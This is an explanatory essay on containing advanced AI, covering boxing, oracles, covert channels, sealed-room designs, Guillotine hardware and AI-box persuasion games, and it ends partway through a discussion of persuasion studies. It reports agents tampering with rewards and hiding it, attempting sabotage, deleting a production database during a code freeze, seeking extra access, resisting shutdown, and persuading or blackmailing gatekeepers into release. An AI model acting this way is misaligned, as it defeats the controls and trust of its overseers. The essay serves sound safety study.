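# Containing advanced AI, and whether safe AI can counter dangerous AI

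## What containment means and how it differs from alignment

Containment means limiting what an AI system can reach and do, by means that do not depend on the system's goals. Running a program on a computer with no network connection contains it, as does a permission setting that lets it read only one folder. Older names for containment are "boxing" and "confinement." Alignment, the other main approach to AI safety, means making an AI system try to do what its developers and users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else. In this sense, a system tries to bring something about if it tends to select actions that lead to it.

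Much of this vocabulary dates from before 2015, when researchers were thinking about hypothetical machines far more intelligent than people, but people now use it for AI products on sale.

### Agents and their shortcuts

Most of those products are agents. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites, whereas a plain chatbot only replies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, includes only systems that can pursue a broad objective such as "make money" by breaking it into smaller goals, and that can change their surroundings through software tools.

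An agent usually consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. The glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the process as a loop in which the agent gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome and begins again. It also defines an agent's "action space" as everything within its reach, meaning its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. "Autonomy" is how independently the agent acts, which in practice means how often it pauses for a person's approval. Containment mainly limits the action space, which can vary separately from autonomy. An agent that never asks permission but can access only a scratch folder will not do much damage.

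Developers train agents by rewarding measured success, so an agent may do something nobody wanted if it scores well. If the measure is whether a piece of code passes its tests, an agent can score well by writing good code or by altering the tests. Researchers call the second approach reward hacking. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) likens it to Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The comparison is imperfect because a person may feel temptation, while an agent selects the shortcut simply because it rates highly under its objective, given the available tools. If the shortcut uses a file or network that was off limits, the badly chosen measure has led to a breach of containment.

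Most known examples of unintended behaviour are harmless, judging by the literature that *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reviews. The more worrying results come from tests that researchers built to provoke them. In one such experiment, described in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, Denison and colleagues saw language models tamper with their own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and try to hide it in seven of those. Later work found that models which had learned to exploit the scoring of coding tasks were also misaligned more broadly, and attempted sabotage 12% of the time in one evaluation built around safety research. These figures are not estimates of how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

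Agents can overstep their limits even without bad scoring, when the task is legitimate and they could have completed it properly. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) demonstrates this in experiments across a range of models and settings. The paper concludes that an agent on a long task has to hold on to the prohibitions as firmly as to the objective. It cites several incidents, including one in 2025 in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything.

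A more general reason to expect trouble is that some things help with almost any goal, including computing power, money, access to other systems and extra copies of oneself. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine whose only task was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and which took over the world's computers to work faster. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro pointed out that a system with copies in several places survives if any one of them is deleted. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, argued that even a machine whose only task is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

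The evidence for this in real systems is mixed. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* cites a study of reward-seeking models that found no sign of general self-preservation. But Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate one of the 2026 escapes, described agents that worked to get better internet access because it might be useful. Omohundro cautiously described such drives as tendencies that will be present unless something specifically counteracts them. Limiting access is one way to counteract them.

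The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for the extreme outcome in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes in its summary of the report that some find it implausible. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely. The report defines "misaligned" broadly, to include goals that conflict with the intentions of society at large as well as those of developers and users.

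### Bostrom's two kinds of control

The standard classification of ways to make advanced AI safe comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom starts from a familiar problem in economics: someone you hire to find you a house has their own interests and knows things you don't, such as how many houses they really looked at. Engineers who build a very capable AI face the same problem with the AI. Bostrom sorts the remedies into two groups. Capability control limits what the system can do, whatever its motives. Motivation selection gives it motives that make it harmless or helpful. Engineers have to apply either remedy before the system becomes more capable than they are, because afterwards it may be able to refuse.

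Bostrom lists four main methods of capability control, which the legal scholar John Danaher summarizes for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute.

Boxing restricts the channels between the system and the world. At the extreme, the system has no network and no moving parts, and it can answer typed questions only with "yes" or "no". In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Bloom and Multicore say it is difficult to keep the system from acting on the world and to keep it from talking somebody into letting it out.

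Incentive methods arrange a system's surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals best. In Bostrom's most detailed example, a system's final goal is to collect secret strings of numbers, which its operators hand over one at a time and can destroy. The first string is worth 99% of all the value the system could ever obtain, the second is worth 99% of what remains, and so on. If misbehaving carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next string, and cooperating less than 1%, then misbehaving lowers the value the system can expect by about 1% of the total. A long-range plot to secure the later strings would gain it only roughly 0.01%, because those strings together are worth 1% of the total and a cooperating system can already expect to receive nearly all of them, so the system cooperates. Bostrom doubts that this would work in practice, partly because the system might come to distrust the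 people who hold the strings and take precautions against them.

Stunting limits the system itself by giving it slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data (only peptide chemistry, for example). The limits have to be strict enough that the system can't work around them, but not so strict that it becomes ordinary software. It is also hard to know how much a capable system could infer from data that look narrow to us.

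Tripwires are monitors that trigger a shutdown. They might watch for attempts to send a radio signal from inside the box, sudden jumps in ability, or changes in how the system represents its own goals. Bostrom worries as much about the staff as the machine, because developers whose project keeps halting may grow impatient with the alarms.

Capability control is thus slightly wider than containment. Boxing and stunting fit the definition of containment, and tripwires add an off switch. The number-string scheme does not fit, because it works only on a system that values the strings. Danaher finds the incentive category confusing for much the same reason, since it seems to overlap with motivation selection.

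Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) covers motivation selection. Developers might write rules directly into the system, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, but a robot that must never let a human come to harm could put everyone into an artificial coma. They might instead give the system a procedure for working out what people would want on reflection, or start with a mind that already has decent motives, such as a human one, and make it more intelligent. The remaining option, "domesticity", is to give the system goals so modest that it has no interest in the wider world. The usual example is an oracle, an AI system built only to answer questions, but even getting an answer exactly right could require enormous resources.

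The two groups can be used together. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, observes in *Superintelligence 14* that domesticity might go well with a physical box, so that the system is trapped and also does not want to escape. Bostrom recommends capability control only as a supplement to getting the motives right.

### Shutdown, and Suleyman's wider sense

Shutdown ends a system's operation, while containment restricts the system as it runs. People often respond to concerns about AI by saying that we can turn it off. Brian Clegg made this point in a review of Bostrom's book, which Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 13*, suggesting that we could shut down the power station if necessary. But shutdown also depends on containment, because an off switch reaches only the copies that the operators know about and still control, and modern AI systems often run on many machines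 at once. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved that a broad class of agents can learn to be indifferent to whether anyone presses the switch, which removes the motive to resist. However, an indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the switch working, and could disable it by accident.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, also uses "containment" in a much broader sense in his book *The Coming Wave*. In *From the Page* (2025), an extract from the book, he defines it as the power to keep technologies in check, and to shut them down where necessary, from the first research through to everyday use. Containment in this sense applies to an entire technology and its spread through society, and its means include law, treaties and commercial incentives as well as engineering. In another extract, *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), he asks readers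 to picture guardrails and not a "magic box". He concedes that such containment does not look possible, but insists that it must be.

Suleyman has since used the word more narrowly. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he defines "contain" as secure and control, and "align" as making a system care enough about humans not to harm them. His use of "contain" is close to the engineering sense, which is the one that matters from here on. The broader sense is still relevant because perfectly containing one company's system does nothing about its competitors' systems, and Suleyman's book is largely about that problem.

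### How safety and alignment come apart

Containment and alignment do not have quite the same goal, as a distinction drawn by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes shows. He uses "alignment" for what a system is trying to do and "safety" for what it actually does. A system is safe, in his sense, if its behaviour causes nothing its own designers would judge a catastrophic accident. He writes about future human-level systems, but the distinction holds for any agent.

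A system can be aligned and still be unsafe. In a joking example from Byrnes, a designer wants a clean floor and the machine does try to mop it, but it is so clumsy that it does great damage. He also gives serious examples. People might ask for a fusion power plant design, get exactly that, and never think to ask whether the same design makes nuclear weapons easier to build. Or an aligned system might try in good faith to build its successor and get the successor's motives wrong.

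In the opposite case, safety depends entirely on containment. Nobody knows the system's motives, but its constraints are so tight that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.

Byrnes thinks that developers who solved alignment could probably muddle through to safety, since they could ask the system to help them see what they had overlooked. He considers safety without alignment implausible, or so restrictive that it amounts to not building the system. He still wants better sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments that restrict what a program can access, because a system's motives are unsettled for part of its training. His doubts about safety without alignment apply somewhat less to today's agents, because they concern machines that might outwit any constraint, while an agent can delete a database simply because it had a permission it should not have had. Containment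 also covers accidents like the one in his clumsy mop example, which alignment by definition does not.

His notion of safety covers only accidents, as he acknowledges. If a malicious person directs an AI system to do harm and it does, he does not count that as a safety failure, just as "nuclear weapons safety" does not cover a deliberate launch.

### Safe, beneficial and defending AI

A safe AI system does no harm itself, a standard that even a system nobody ever switches on would meet. A beneficial AI is an aligned system used for people's good, including their protection. Suleyman's favourite example is medical diagnosis, and in the same 2025 essay he calls being contained, aligned and safe "basics but not enough". A defending AI is a beneficial AI whose task is to prevent, detect or stop harm by other AI systems or by the people who use them. An example is a system that searches a hospital's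 software for flaws so that engineers can repair them before an attacker's AI finds them.

The difference matters because making one system safe does not make the others safe. If nine developers contain their systems and a tenth does not, the nine boxes offer no protection against the tenth system. Grace raises this concern about capability control in general, which seems to stall a powerful AI without providing a way to use it fully. That leaves a careful developer exposed as soon as someone else is less careful. She then wonders whether this is too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might still be useful enough to help make the situation more stable. To do that, it would need some of the access to the world that containment withholds.

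The first question is how far containment can go, especially when the contained system may be more capable than the people who built it. The second is whether, even with the best possible containment, only another AI could stop dangerous AI that nobody has contained.

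## Designs for sealing an AI system off from the world

A container that allowed no output would be secure but useless. The proposals differ mainly in how much output they allow, from a single choice from a fixed list to supervised use of the internet, and in the assumptions their safety depends on.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The problem of confining a program is older than AI safety. In the early 1970s many people shared each large computer, and a customer might run confidential data through a program that somebody else had written. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to prevent such a program from passing information to anyone except its caller. If the program leaked the data, the customer would generally see no sign of it, because the program would still return an answer.

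Some routes out are obvious, such as a temporary file or a message to another program. Others are legitimate, such as a bill that the program has to send, which can also carry other information. Lampson used the name "covert channels" for features of a system that nobody intended for communication. For example, many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another has it open for reading. A confined program can open and close a file, and a cooperating program outside can check whether the file is locked, which gives them a one-bit signal. At ten signals a second, they could send 10,000 bits, about a page of text, in about 17 minutes. A program can also signal by varying how much it computes relative to how much it reads and writes.

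Lampson's remedy was to list every channel and block each one. He thought the number of channels was surprisingly large but finite, and he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify all of them in a system of even moderate complexity. A confined program can still leak information through any channel missing from the list. Channels are hard to eliminate because programs that share a disk or processor affect each other's timing, and engineers can't stop that completely without giving up much of the efficiency of sharing. Operating systems now routinely block the ordinary channels, but covert ones remain difficult. AI makes the problem somewhat harder, because a dishonest author had to plan the leak in Lampson's program, whereas a capable AI system might find a channel by itself while running.

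### Containers for testing unknown systems

In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy wanted a container in which developers could test an artificial general intelligence (AGI) before knowing its motives or abilities. An AGI is a system with roughly human ability across most mental tasks. Developers would send test tasks into the container and get back results and logs. The problem is partly circular, because the tests needed to find out whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe.

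One example is a system trained only to get high scores at *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have found bugs that let them set the score to the largest number the game's memory can hold. A capable system might find those bugs too, and then find flaws in the software running the game that allow an even higher score. It would end up running freely on a server even though it had only pursued points.

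They set out six requirements for a container:

- It blocks unintended inputs and outputs, including radio interference and deleted files still on the disk.
- It keeps logs and debugging information out of the system's control, so that developers see what really happened.
- It includes checks that shut the system down, and the system can neither remove them nor study them in detail.
- Developers can rerun a test on the same inputs and get the same result.
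- Developers can return the hardware to a clean state afterwards.
- Tests that run at the same time cannot communicate with each other.

People often suggest air-gapping the computer, which means disconnecting it from every network. That helps with the first requirement but doesn't protect the test data or the hardware. An air gap also tends not to last, because developers under pressure may create connections to get around a technical problem. In 2016, no available software met all six requirements.

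*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) also sorts containment by how much it burdens developers. Light containment is about as much trouble as using a software library, and includes firewalls, virtual machines (simulated computers inside a real one) and ordinary software sandboxes. Medium containment noticeably slows the work, and includes specialized hardware and preventing the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment severely limits what the system is good for. Examples include putting the data centre somewhere very inaccessible, or allowing only a few yes-or-no answers and shuffling them before anyone reads them. Babcock and colleagues expected developers in a competitive field to refuse heavy measures.

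Babcock and colleagues found that every major sandboxing and virtualization product they examined had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. They therefore proposed combining different kinds of protection, such as physical isolation, a virtual machine and a programming language that prevents memory errors, with alarms that stop the system after the first breach. This works if the flaws in the different layers are unrelated and the alarm goes off in time. Most of the parts exist, but they are not well suited to AI. For example, AI systems need graphics processors, whose driver software is complicated and requires deep access to the machine.

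Containment has one advantage over ordinary computer security. Developers control everything a contained system learns from, so they can hide details of the container from it. Developers of today's language models have largely given up that control by training on much of the public internet. Keeping it would be difficult anyway, because a system meant to learn what people value needs a lot of information about people, which would also help it manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues accept that containment is not a long-term solution. They want to use it to test systems until developers get the systems' motives right.

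### Oracles, and why answers affect events

The oracle is the best-known design for a system that people would use as well as test. An oracle takes questions as text and answers in text, and its operators might keep it in a shielded cage inside a concrete bunker. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the design in a 2012 paper, *Thinking Inside the Box*, and a shorter companion piece, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, covers the main ideas.

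One attraction of an oracle is that people with very different values could agree on what makes it safe: it stays in the box and answers accurately. By contrast, libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to act on their own values.

But an oracle can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. It might persuade its operators to release it, give them a design with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dared to switch it off. It could also change events just by predicting them. If a trusted oracle forecasts a bank's collapse, depositors may withdraw their money and cause it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) lists this effect, called performativity, among the basic problems with oracles. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that an oracle rewarded for accuracy has an incentive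 to phrase its answers so that they come true. But people who ask about future risks usually want to prevent them, which would make the predictions wrong.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests some sensible precautions. Operators could ask only questions that people could eventually solve themselves, and check a thousand of the answers. They would need to pick these at random after the oracle had replied, so that it could not behave well only on the tests. They could also put the same question to several differently built oracles that cannot communicate, which could deceive people only if they all independently chose the same lie. The paper still calls the search for controls "generally discouraging" and treats physical measures as necessary but insufficient.

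### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose two fixes in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They start with a deliberately pessimistic model in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs would lead to its release, and release would bring it the maximum reward. An ordinary oracle in that position chooses the output that frees it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's first repair is the counterfactual oracle. Operators ask it for a measurable quantity, such as a company's share price in three months. Usually they shut the oracle down as soon as it has answered, give it no reward, and only then read the answer. Occasionally, at random, a mechanism hides the answer from everybody, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automated system then stores the answer, waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

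Let F be the true figure and o the oracle's answer. Let I be 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it does not. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where S is a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring predictions whose average is highest when the oracle reports its honest expectation. A common choice is minus the squared error, S = −(F − o)². If erasures happen with probability p, the oracle's expected reward is then

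−p × [variance of F + (mean of F − o)²]

with both the variance and the mean taken over erased episodes only. In those episodes nobody reads the answer, so the answer cannot change either of them. The oracle does best by making the second term zero, which means setting o equal to the mean. In other words, it reports what it expects to happen if nobody hears its prediction. Manipulating a reader gains it nothing, because whenever there is a reader the reward is zero.

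Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If people did see it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the network's prediction. A company due to make 6 would make 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. As training went on, the network's error fell to zero in the erased episodes but not in the others, where each forecast changed the result. Under the same formula, an oracle rewarded for accuracy in public would have learned to forecast 10.5 for that company, which would then have made exactly 10.5.

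The argument for this design fails if the oracle can fool the automated judge or influence it through the stored answer. The judge must also be able to find out the truth, which limits the questions operators can ask. To ask whether a medical treatment works, they have to run the trial even in the erased cases, without having seen the prediction. They also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could anticipate this, and would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

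Another drawback is that the oracle learns only from erased episodes. If one answer in a hundred is erased, it learns nothing from the other 99. In the variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasures happen only inside the world model that the system uses for planning, so nobody has to discard real answers. But that variant seems to depend on the planning model being right about a situation that never occurs. The original version is conventional machine learning. Bloom and Multicore list a post by the researcher Wei Dai whose title equates it with ordinary supervised learning on randomly selected episodes. Developers could build such an oracle today, but the published test is the toy experiment with 26 companies.

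### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second fix is a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose its answers from a fixed list. Its operators have made sure, as far as they can, that no answer on the list could lead to the oracle's release.

An AI that can only choose from a list of N answers conveys at most log₂ N bits per choice, so a choice among 1,024 answers conveys at most 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A careful person could read all 1,024 answers in an afternoon and cross out any that looked dangerous. A 2,000-character page of free text, at five bits per character (enough for 32 letters and punctuation marks), carries 10,000 bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pages, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Most of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for anyone to examine.

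Operators can easily undo the limit by accident. Suppose they trust only messages of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This is safe if they can check the first half before they ask for the second. But if they can check only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain if it gets them released. A single oracle that collects rewards over many questions could also send such a message in pieces. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore insist that each reward depend only on the next answer.

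This oracle's answers are never erased, so it can still make self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose it picks the stock that will do best over the next week from a list of N, and the stock it picks finishes in position r. A natural reward is (N − r)/(N − 1), which gives 1 for the best stock and 0 for the worst. But if investors read the answer and buy that stock, they may push it to the top. The design suits questions where publishing the answer does not change which answer is best.

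People can also ask an oracle some less clear-cut questions, such as which research project deserves money. A funder could pay for the oracle's choice and for another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The funder's judgement of "better" can be entirely subjective.

Ordinary software that sorts images into fixed categories already has the form of a low-bandwidth oracle. Nobody has demonstrated that a particular list of allowed answers would contain a highly capable system trying to get out. It may also be hard to find questions worth asking under such restrictions. Armstrong later ran a contest, which Bloom and Multicore also list, offering $1,000 for good questions.

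### A sealed room with the operator inside

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, which allows much more conversation by putting the person who reads the output in the box as well. A human operator sits with the computer in a sealed room, reads the text it displays, types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step scores zero. The operator then leaves with whatever they have learned.

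The agent chooses actions to maximize only its total reward for the current episode. It may be able to infer that there is an outside world, but it can affect that world only through the operator, who can leave only after the episode is over. By then the episode's rewards are fixed, so taking over the world would not increase them.

In the paper's plan for the room, the operator sits in a glass box, surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a metal cage to block radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the computer's memory is erased and explosives destroy the apparatus. According to the paper, this would be less dangerous for the operator than coal mining, and a country or a large company could afford it. The paper also considers whether someone outside could track the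 operator's movements by the neutrinos the operator's body blocks, and concludes that a typical person blocks about one every few years.

The room is not enough on its own, because the agent acts on beliefs it has to learn from experience. Its experience fits a model of the world in which the reward is whatever the operator gives, but it also fits one in which the reward is whatever number is stored in a particular part of the computer's memory. An agent using the second model might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later alter that memory.

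Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour models that use little memory during an episode. A model that needs ℓ units of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, each extra unit halves the weight. A model that tracks events in the outside world during an episode should need more memory than one in which the outside world stays frozen until the door opens. If it always does, the probability that the agent ends up using only harmless models approaches one as β approaches zero.

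The proof depends on that assumption. The paper's evidence for it comes from ten simple simulated control tasks, in which programs that performed well tended to use larger networks for larger environments. The paper presents this only as a sign that people could test the assumption. It also proves that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions in some early episodes and takes over less and less often.

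The agent could still mislead the operator, since it is rewarded for solutions that look convincing. Cohen and colleagues consider that tolerable because people can find the mistake later and ask harder questions next time. They take blackmail more seriously, where the agent might threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. They argue that it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent this by leaving the room and doing nothing. This argument is fairly persuasive against an open threat, but less so if the operator does not realize what their actions will cause.

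The guarantee applies only "in the limit", after an unspecified amount of learning. The arguments for the period before that are informal, and a follow-up, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), does not extend the guarantee to it. The algorithm is also impossible to run, because it has to simulate the whole world alongside many alternative worlds. A company could build the room, but there is not yet a system to put in it. The scheme also goes beyond strict containment because, like Bostrom's strings of numbers, it works only on a system with one particular kind of goal.

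### Turchin's layers and limited uses

*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) collects more than 50 ideas for containing AI from earlier work and arranges them in four levels modelled on the defences of a nuclear power plant. The first level is a design that fails safely, the second is a set of monitors and circuit breakers, and the third is isolation from the outside world. The fourth is a set of speculative measures for stopping a system that has already escaped, comparable to the evacuation zone around a reactor.

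Turchin puts most of his hope in the second level. A "treacherous turn" is the point at which a system that has been cooperating begins to act against its operators. He reasons that a system cannot hide its plans before it has formed the plan to hide them, so a monitor should briefly be able to see that first plan. This opportunity might last a millisecond, and it exists only if people can read the system's reasoning, which he acknowledges they cannot do for most neural networks. He thinks that if isolation is the only defense left, developers have most likely already failed, and he gives it roughly a 10% chance of stopping a hostile system.

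His other main idea is to ration use. If each use of a powerful system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 1,000 uses safely is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. Developers should therefore save the powerful system for problems that need it. Its outputs can be quite rich, provided they are rare. For example, developers might use it once to write a simple program that searches for drugs, then run that program as often as they like.

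The arithmetic for the layers is more doubtful. Turchin supposes that 30 measures each fail 90% of the time. The chance that all 30 fail is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4.2%, but only if the failures are independent. A system clever enough to defeat one measure may well be clever enough to defeat the rest. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together because they share a flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system can beat every measure. The overall chance of failure is then 10% plus 4.2% of the remaining 90%, or nearly 14%, and adding more measures of the same kind can never bring it below 10%. Turchin mentions a version of this objection, which he attributes to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

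He does not claim that his scheme would hold a superintelligence. He guesses, on what he calls intuition, that a system equal to about ten people working together could be both useful and controllable, and that one equal to more than a thousand would break most of the defences. Even below that level, he expects any container to fail eventually. The full scheme is an idealized model that ignores cost, and he estimates that it could cost billions of dollars to build.

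### Guillotine

The most detailed recent design also lets out the most. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes special computers for running potentially dangerous models. The design starts from the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and controls their access to the hardware. On an ordinary computer, the hypervisor shares a processor with the programs it supervises, and traces of one can leak to the other, which is the problem Lampson described.

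Guillotine physically separates the model from the hypervisor that supervises it. The model runs on its own processor cores, and the hypervisor runs on others, with memory that the model's cores are not wired to. The hypervisor can pause the model, inspect and change its memory, or cut its power. The model cannot add new executable code while it runs, which is meant to prevent it from rewriting itself. To use a network, a disk or even a graphics processor, it must leave a request in shared memory. The hypervisor examines the request and carries it out if it is reasonable.

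The system has six levels of isolation. At the "standard" level, the model can receive any input and send any output through supervised channels. "Probation" adds restrictions or extra logging, and "severed" closes every channel but leaves the model running so that people can study it. "Offline" cuts the power and physically disconnects the cables. "Decapitation" damages the cables so that somebody has to replace them, and "immolation" destroys the installation by fire, flooding or other means. If the hypervisor and the control console lose contact with each other, the system goes offline automatically.

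Seven administrators oversee all this. Any three can tighten the restrictions, but loosening them takes five. A model would therefore have to persuade five administrators to get its restrictions loosened, and the same number to prevent the others from tightening them.

Guillotine's standard level allows network connections, so it is a little misleading for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which Mickens directs, to describe the system as air-gapped. The hypervisor warns any computer it contacts that the connection involves a potentially dangerous model, and it refuses to connect to another Guillotine machine, so that two such models cannot improve each other. Mickens and colleagues also want laws requiring high-risk models to run on this kind of hardware, with in-person inspections of the locks and kill switches.

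Guillotine is a proposal, with no prototype and no measurements of how much it would slow a model down. It covers models in use but not training. Its weakest point is the detector for model misbehavior. Mickens and colleagues suggest some existing techniques for it, such as filtering responses or monitoring the model's internal activity, but otherwise leave its workings unspecified, even though the rest of the design depends on it. If the detector misses a harmful output at the standard level, the hypervisor will send it out like any other.

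## Human gatekeepers and the cost of a box that is too tight

All of these designs let something out, and the gatekeeper is the person or mechanism that decides what. A gatekeeper who refuses everything makes the system useless, but one who reads its output may be open to persuasion.

### The usefulness dilemma

A system is useful only if its output changes what people do, and any such output lets the system influence the world. A perfectly sealed system is therefore useless.

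In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) imagined developers building highly intelligent systems inside a simulated world designed so that nothing the systems do there can get them out. The developers study the systems before deciding whether to give them access to our world. Chalmers called a truly leakproof version "impossible, or at least pointless", because the developers have to observe the simulation to learn anything, and whatever they observe affects them. They can also choose to open the simulation, and many of its benefits may depend on their doing so. A system that could talk to them might describe the diseases it would cure if released.

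He thought cutting off conversation would not be enough. A superintelligence that had read enough human writing could work out how its observers think and behave accordingly, so the developers would also have to keep information about people from reaching it. Even then, he thought it would almost certainly get out if it tried. He was describing a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He was more hopeful about earlier systems, which he expected people could observe for a while without giving them any control.

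The logic of the dilemma is sound, but it shows only that a useful system has some influence, not how much. To conclude that an imperfectly sealed system is unsafe, we also have to assume that a capable system can do serious harm through any channel. People who favour narrow or checkable outputs reject that assumption.

A narrow output might be a choice from a fixed list, as with the low-bandwidth oracle. The number of bits is a poor guide to the danger, since a one-bit "yes" could be the answer to whether a new reactor is safe to run. A better guide is to compare the best and worst outcomes that could follow from the answer. Suppose a system picks one of 10,000 molecules for a laboratory to test, and the laboratory would test any of them with the same precautions. A good choice might lead to a drug, while a bad one wastes a test, so the system has influence but little ability to do harm.

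Checkable outputs work similarly. If a system produces a mathematical proof, a small program can verify each step and reject any proof of a false theorem, however persuasive it sounds. The system can still influence which true theorems people learn, but that is much less worrying. Most work is harder to check. Tests of a computer program cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test, and often the only way to check advice about business strategy is to follow it.

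So the reply turns the dilemma into a trade-off rather than escaping it, and for some jobs the trade-off is very good. Chalmers thought systems limited to answering questions might be a useful first step, but he doubted the arrangement would last, because somebody would eventually build systems with goals of their own.

### The AI-box games

An AI that can output free text might also persuade its human gatekeeper to release it. In 2002 Yudkowsky began testing this with a role-play. He played a boxed AI, another person played the gatekeeper, and they talked for at least two hours in a private text chat. Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if they hadn't released the AI by the end.

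He wrote down fuller rules after those two games. The AI player can say anything, true or false, but can't offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Only a voluntary decision to release the AI counts as a win. The AI player doesn't win if the gatekeeper only accepts a blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to escape, so the game tests persuasion and ignores any harm an output might do by itself. Some of the rules help the AI player. The gatekeeper has sole power over the decision and can't consult friends, and if the gatekeeper asks to test a supposed cure for cancer, the AI player announces the result.

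Yudkowsky, playing the AI, won both games in 2002 and one of three later ones, according to *AI-box experiment*, a wiki article about the game. Justin Corwin played the AI in another 26 games, with no time limit. Corwin approached his gatekeepers, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had approached Yudkowsky. LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* reports that both men won many of their games, but not all.

These results are hard to interpret, and Yudkowsky himself describes them as "strictly anecdotal evidence". He has not published his transcripts, and under his rules neither player may reveal anything but the outcome unless both agree. He keeps the exchanges secret because he thinks sceptics would read the winning argument and decide that it wouldn't have worked on them. But the secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out more mundane explanations, such as a gatekeeper giving in to help publicize the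 danger.

Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. That makes his wins more striking, but people who seek out such a game may not resemble the staff of a secure laboratory. In the two games of 2002, the gatekeepers also had only $10 or $20 to lose, although gatekeepers offered stakes of thousands of dollars for the later three. The AI was played by a human, who may have been far less persuasive than a superintelligence would be. Even if the five games were a random sample, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate between about 15% and 95%. The wins are still evidence that someone who has firmly decided to say no can change their mind.

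### Experiments with real AI systems

Researchers can now use an actual AI system in place of the human player, and they have run much larger experiments, mostly about politics. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on a political issue. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved participants' agreement 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to a control group. The estimate for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after talking with one of the models, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original effect.

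These are large effects by the standards of political campaigning. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, conversations with a model raised support for an immigration policy by about 20 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5.

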